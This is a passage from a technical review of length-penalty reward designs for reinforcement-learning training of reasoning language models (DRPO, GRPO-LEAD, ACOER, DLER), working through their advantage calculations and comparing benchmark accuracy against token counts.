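Conditioning raised accuracy with both algorithms but also produced more answers over the limit. It also made the weights work as intended, since lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long answers. But a correct answer over the limit still gets only half the reward of one within it, so with these weights the model should stay within the limit unless going over would at least double its chance of being correct.

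Li and colleagues go further with DRPO, which never compares the length of a correct answer with that of a wrong one. It has one term that makes correct answers more probable and another that makes wrong ones less probable. Length affects only the first term, where each correct answer gets the weight

exp((1 − L/C)/κ) / (average of the same quantity over the correct answers)

Here C is the maximum length, and κ (λ in the paper) sets how strongly the method favours brevity, with smaller values favouring it more. The four wrong rollouts have no such weights, so none of them gains from being short.

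If all four answers were correct and C were 8,000, the weights at κ = 0.5 would be 1.82, 1.10, 0.67 and 0.41. None is negative, which solves the problem Li and colleagues set out to fix. At κ = 0.1, however, the weights would be 3.67, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.002. The update would almost ignore the longest answer, which would probably still become rarer as the others became more probable.

Adding a length term to DRPO cut the 7B model's average answer from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens. Li and colleagues report a 2.6% loss of performance. Based on their efficiency score, this appears to be a relative loss, from about 73.3% to 71.4% accuracy. When they ran Arora and Zanette's method, answers shrank from 2,975 to 1,841 tokens and performance fell by 7.1%. On grade-school problems, a 1.5B model trained with DRPO used 77% fewer tokens and lost only 1.1% of its performance, but losses were larger on harder problems.

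These figures come from the most accurate checkpoint of each 1,000-step run, so a later collapse would not appear in them. The tests also stopped answers at 8,000 tokens, which favours models that write less.

### A negative reward for wrong answers

Zhang and Zuo (2025), in *GRPO-LEAD*, argue that shortening is only part of the problem. If a wrong answer scores 0, a guess costs nothing, and under a token limit it is better than an unfinished solution. They observed that the average accuracy of single answers rose in training while the number of problems solved in every sample fell. Removing the length reward did not stop this, though adding it made the decline faster. Their reward is

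exp(−αz) for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one

where z is how many standard deviations the answer is longer than the average correct answer, and α is 0.05. Ignoring length, an answer with probability p of being correct now has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. Zhang and Zuo report that this improved both average accuracy and consistency.

The explanation doesn't fit GRPO well. With no length term, scores of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If an unfinished answer also scores −1, guessing is still better than not finishing. To discourage guesses, the reward would need a separate score for giving no answer.

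The negative reward matters when there is a length term because it doubles the gap between right and wrong answers, which roughly halves the influence of length in mixed groups. Halving α would have nearly the same effect. The four wrong rollouts each have a reward of −1 and an advantage of 0.

Zhang and Zuo also multiply the advantages by a factor that depends on how often the model solves the problem, so that mistakes on easy problems count more. But in a group with no mistakes, the negative advantages go to long correct answers. With the published settings, the factor is about 1.5 for these long answers and 0.48 for the short ones. If the four rollouts were all correct, their advantages would be +0.66, +0.21, −0.70 and −1.98, so the update would discourage the longest answer three times as strongly as it encouraged the shortest.

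When Lee and colleagues reran GRPO-LEAD, its MATH-500 score fell from 88.8% at step 200 to 55.8% at step 1,200. Zhang and Zuo had trained their 7B models for about 200 steps and kept the best checkpoints. But the rerun was not a fair test of their method, because it replaced exp(−αz) with exp(−L/L_max). A correct answer at the token limit scores 0.37 under the replacement formula, while a correct answer two standard deviations longer than average scores 0.90 under the original.

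### Penalties that respond to accuracy

Other designs change the penalty during training. *Shorten After You're Right*, the later paper by Yuan and colleagues, delays it until training accuracy is improving steadily. Until then the reward is just c, so the four wrong rollouts have no effect. Lee and colleagues describe the later penalty as applying only to correct rollouts, which would keep the advantages of the four wrong ones at 0 after it starts.

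Delaying the length penalty makes most sense for a model that can't yet solve many problems, since it needs room to learn longer solutions. Once the penalty is on, though, the lengths that maximise reward are the same as if it had been there from the start, and a long training run can still reach them.

ACOER, the design by Lee and colleagues, keeps adjusting the penalty. A wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores

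1 + α · log(1 + 5(1 − L/B)) / log 6

again leaving out the formatting reward. The four wrong rollouts therefore have advantages of 0. The length budget B and the strength α follow these rules:

- **Budget:** B is 0.85 times a moving average of the length of correct answers, and at least 512 tokens.
- **Strength:** α starts at 0.02 and rises by 2% at each update, unless accuracy has dropped by two percentage points or more over the last 100 steps, in which case α falls by 5%. It stays between 0.01 and 0.50, and the adjustments begin after 200 steps.

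As printed, the bonus is undefined for any answer of 1.2 × B tokens or more, because the logarithm has no value there. Since 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, this includes every correct answer at least 2% longer than the moving average. The training code must have handled those answers differently.

After training, answers were 33% to 62% shorter on the four tests, and accuracy was level or higher on three of them and 0.4 points lower on MATH-500:

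| Test | Before training | ACOER, step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8% / 5,553 tokens | 88.4% / 2,134 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4% / 7,958 | 78.1% / 3,509 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3% / 9,579 | 55.3% / 5,177 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% / 13,298 | 36.7% / 8,922 |

The AIME gain is only two problems, too few to count for much. On MATH-500, answers became 62% shorter, but accuracy on the hardest of the five difficulty levels fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, which is five fewer problems solved. One more problem was solved at each of the three middle levels. The loss at the hardest level could easily be due to chance, and the gain on the 1,324 problems of MATH-Hard is evidence against a general decline on hard problems.

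It is less clear that the adaptive rules prevented a collapse. Lee and colleagues report one ACOER run, which did not collapse. Of their two runs with a fixed correct-only bonus, one collapsed and the other did not, so a single ACOER run is weak evidence that ACOER is safer.

Under these rules, α would keep rising to its maximum even if accuracy fell by 1.9 points every 100 steps, a loss of 19 points over 1,000 steps. Lowering α also can't reduce the pressure to shorten answers to problems that the model always solves, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels α there.

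With a linear bonus, a shrinking budget makes each saved token worth more as training proceeds, whereas a fixed limit keeps its value constant. This is the opposite of what Lee and colleagues say, which is that the moving budget prevents small savings from earning ever larger bonuses. The logarithm does help, because a token saved near zero length earns only a sixth as much as one saved near the budget.

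### A plain token limit

The simplest design has no length term at all. In an earlier paper by the team behind GDPO, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, use

R = c if L ≤ 4,000, otherwise 0

The four wrong rollouts all score 0. Below the limit, extra tokens do not lower the reward, so in the two-problem example the best policy can use all 4,000 tokens. Accuracy is then 19% on the hard problem and 95% on the easy one, an average of 57%. This is better than the correct-only penalty at λ = 0.0001, but the reward does not favour shortening the easy answer, which originally used only 3,000 tokens.

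A hard limit can starve the training of useful examples. At first, all 16 rollouts scored 0 on nearly half of the problems, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 scored 1 on about 40% of the problems. Liu and colleagues respond with three changes to the algorithm:

1. They drop groups whose rewards are all 0 or all 1 and draw new problems.
2. They subtract the group's mean reward but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch.
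3. They let each update raise the probability of rare tokens further than usual. The usual cap often affects words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which can begin a new line of reasoning.

The second change would help even with the reward c − λL. At λ = 0.00001, the 2,000-token wrong rollout scores 0.03 above its group's mean. With a batch standard deviation of 0.46, its advantage would be about +0.07 instead of +1.34, and a smaller λ would reduce it further.

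With these changes, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used 69% fewer tokens on average over five tests, down from 7,747 to 2,405. Its accuracy rose slightly on all five tests, and on AIME 2024 it went from 55.4% to 55.6%. Liu and colleagues also tried three more elaborate length penalties with the same algorithm, which shifted the balance between accuracy and length but did not clearly improve on the plain limit. They conclude that earlier methods lost accuracy mainly because of the training algorithm, not the penalty.

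An 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model was an exception in their own results. Trained with a limit of 6,000 tokens, it fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME 2024, though it improved slightly on three of the other four tests. The team attributes the drop to the public training data, which may be too easy for that model. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaled by 0.7, to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% and still used 46% fewer tokens than the original.

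*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, by a rival team, reports less favourable results for DLER. The released 7B DLER model scores 49.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 52.4% for the starting model, and 35.6% on AIME 2025, compared with 39.4%. It scores slightly higher than the starting model on two easier tests. A length limit reduces accuracy most on problems that need long solutions. Another method tested in the same paper, based on a 4,000-token limit, scored 32.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 41.0% for ordinary GRPO, but was within a point of GRPO on MATH-500.

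### Stopping early or lowering the coefficient

Developers may not need a new reward if they stop training before the damage starts. The experiments by Lee and colleagues allow a direct comparison, because every run used the same model, data and settings:

| Run | Step | MATH-500 | MATH-Hard | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length term | 1,000 | 88.8% / 4,091 tokens | 77.6% / 6,277 | 56.2% / 7,982 |
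| GRPO+LP | 400 | 86.8% / 3,279 | 77.8% / 5,186 | 54.2% / 7,150 |
| ReCut | 400 | 87.6% / 2,487 | 73.6% / 4,191 | 55.0% / 5,888 |
| ACOER | 1,200 | 88.4% / 2,134 | 78.1% / 3,509 | 55.3% / 5,177 |

GRPO+LP and ReCut both collapsed later. At step 400, ReCut had saved 55% of the tokens on MATH-500, close to ACOER's 62%, in a third as many training steps. ACOER is better on all three tests, but only its advantage over ReCut on MATH-Hard is clearly larger than the noise in accuracy. However, Lee and colleagues chose step 400 after seeing the whole run, whereas a developer would have to pick a checkpoint without knowing how later ones would perform.

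Lowering λ is just as simple and changes the objective directly. In the two-problem example, a correct-only penalty at λ = 0.00003 lowers average accuracy by less than one point and still shortens the easy answer by about 30%. With standard GRPO, though, a smaller λ does not weaken the pressure to shorten answers in groups where only length differs. Developers who lower λ should therefore also drop those groups or stop dividing by each group's standard deviation.
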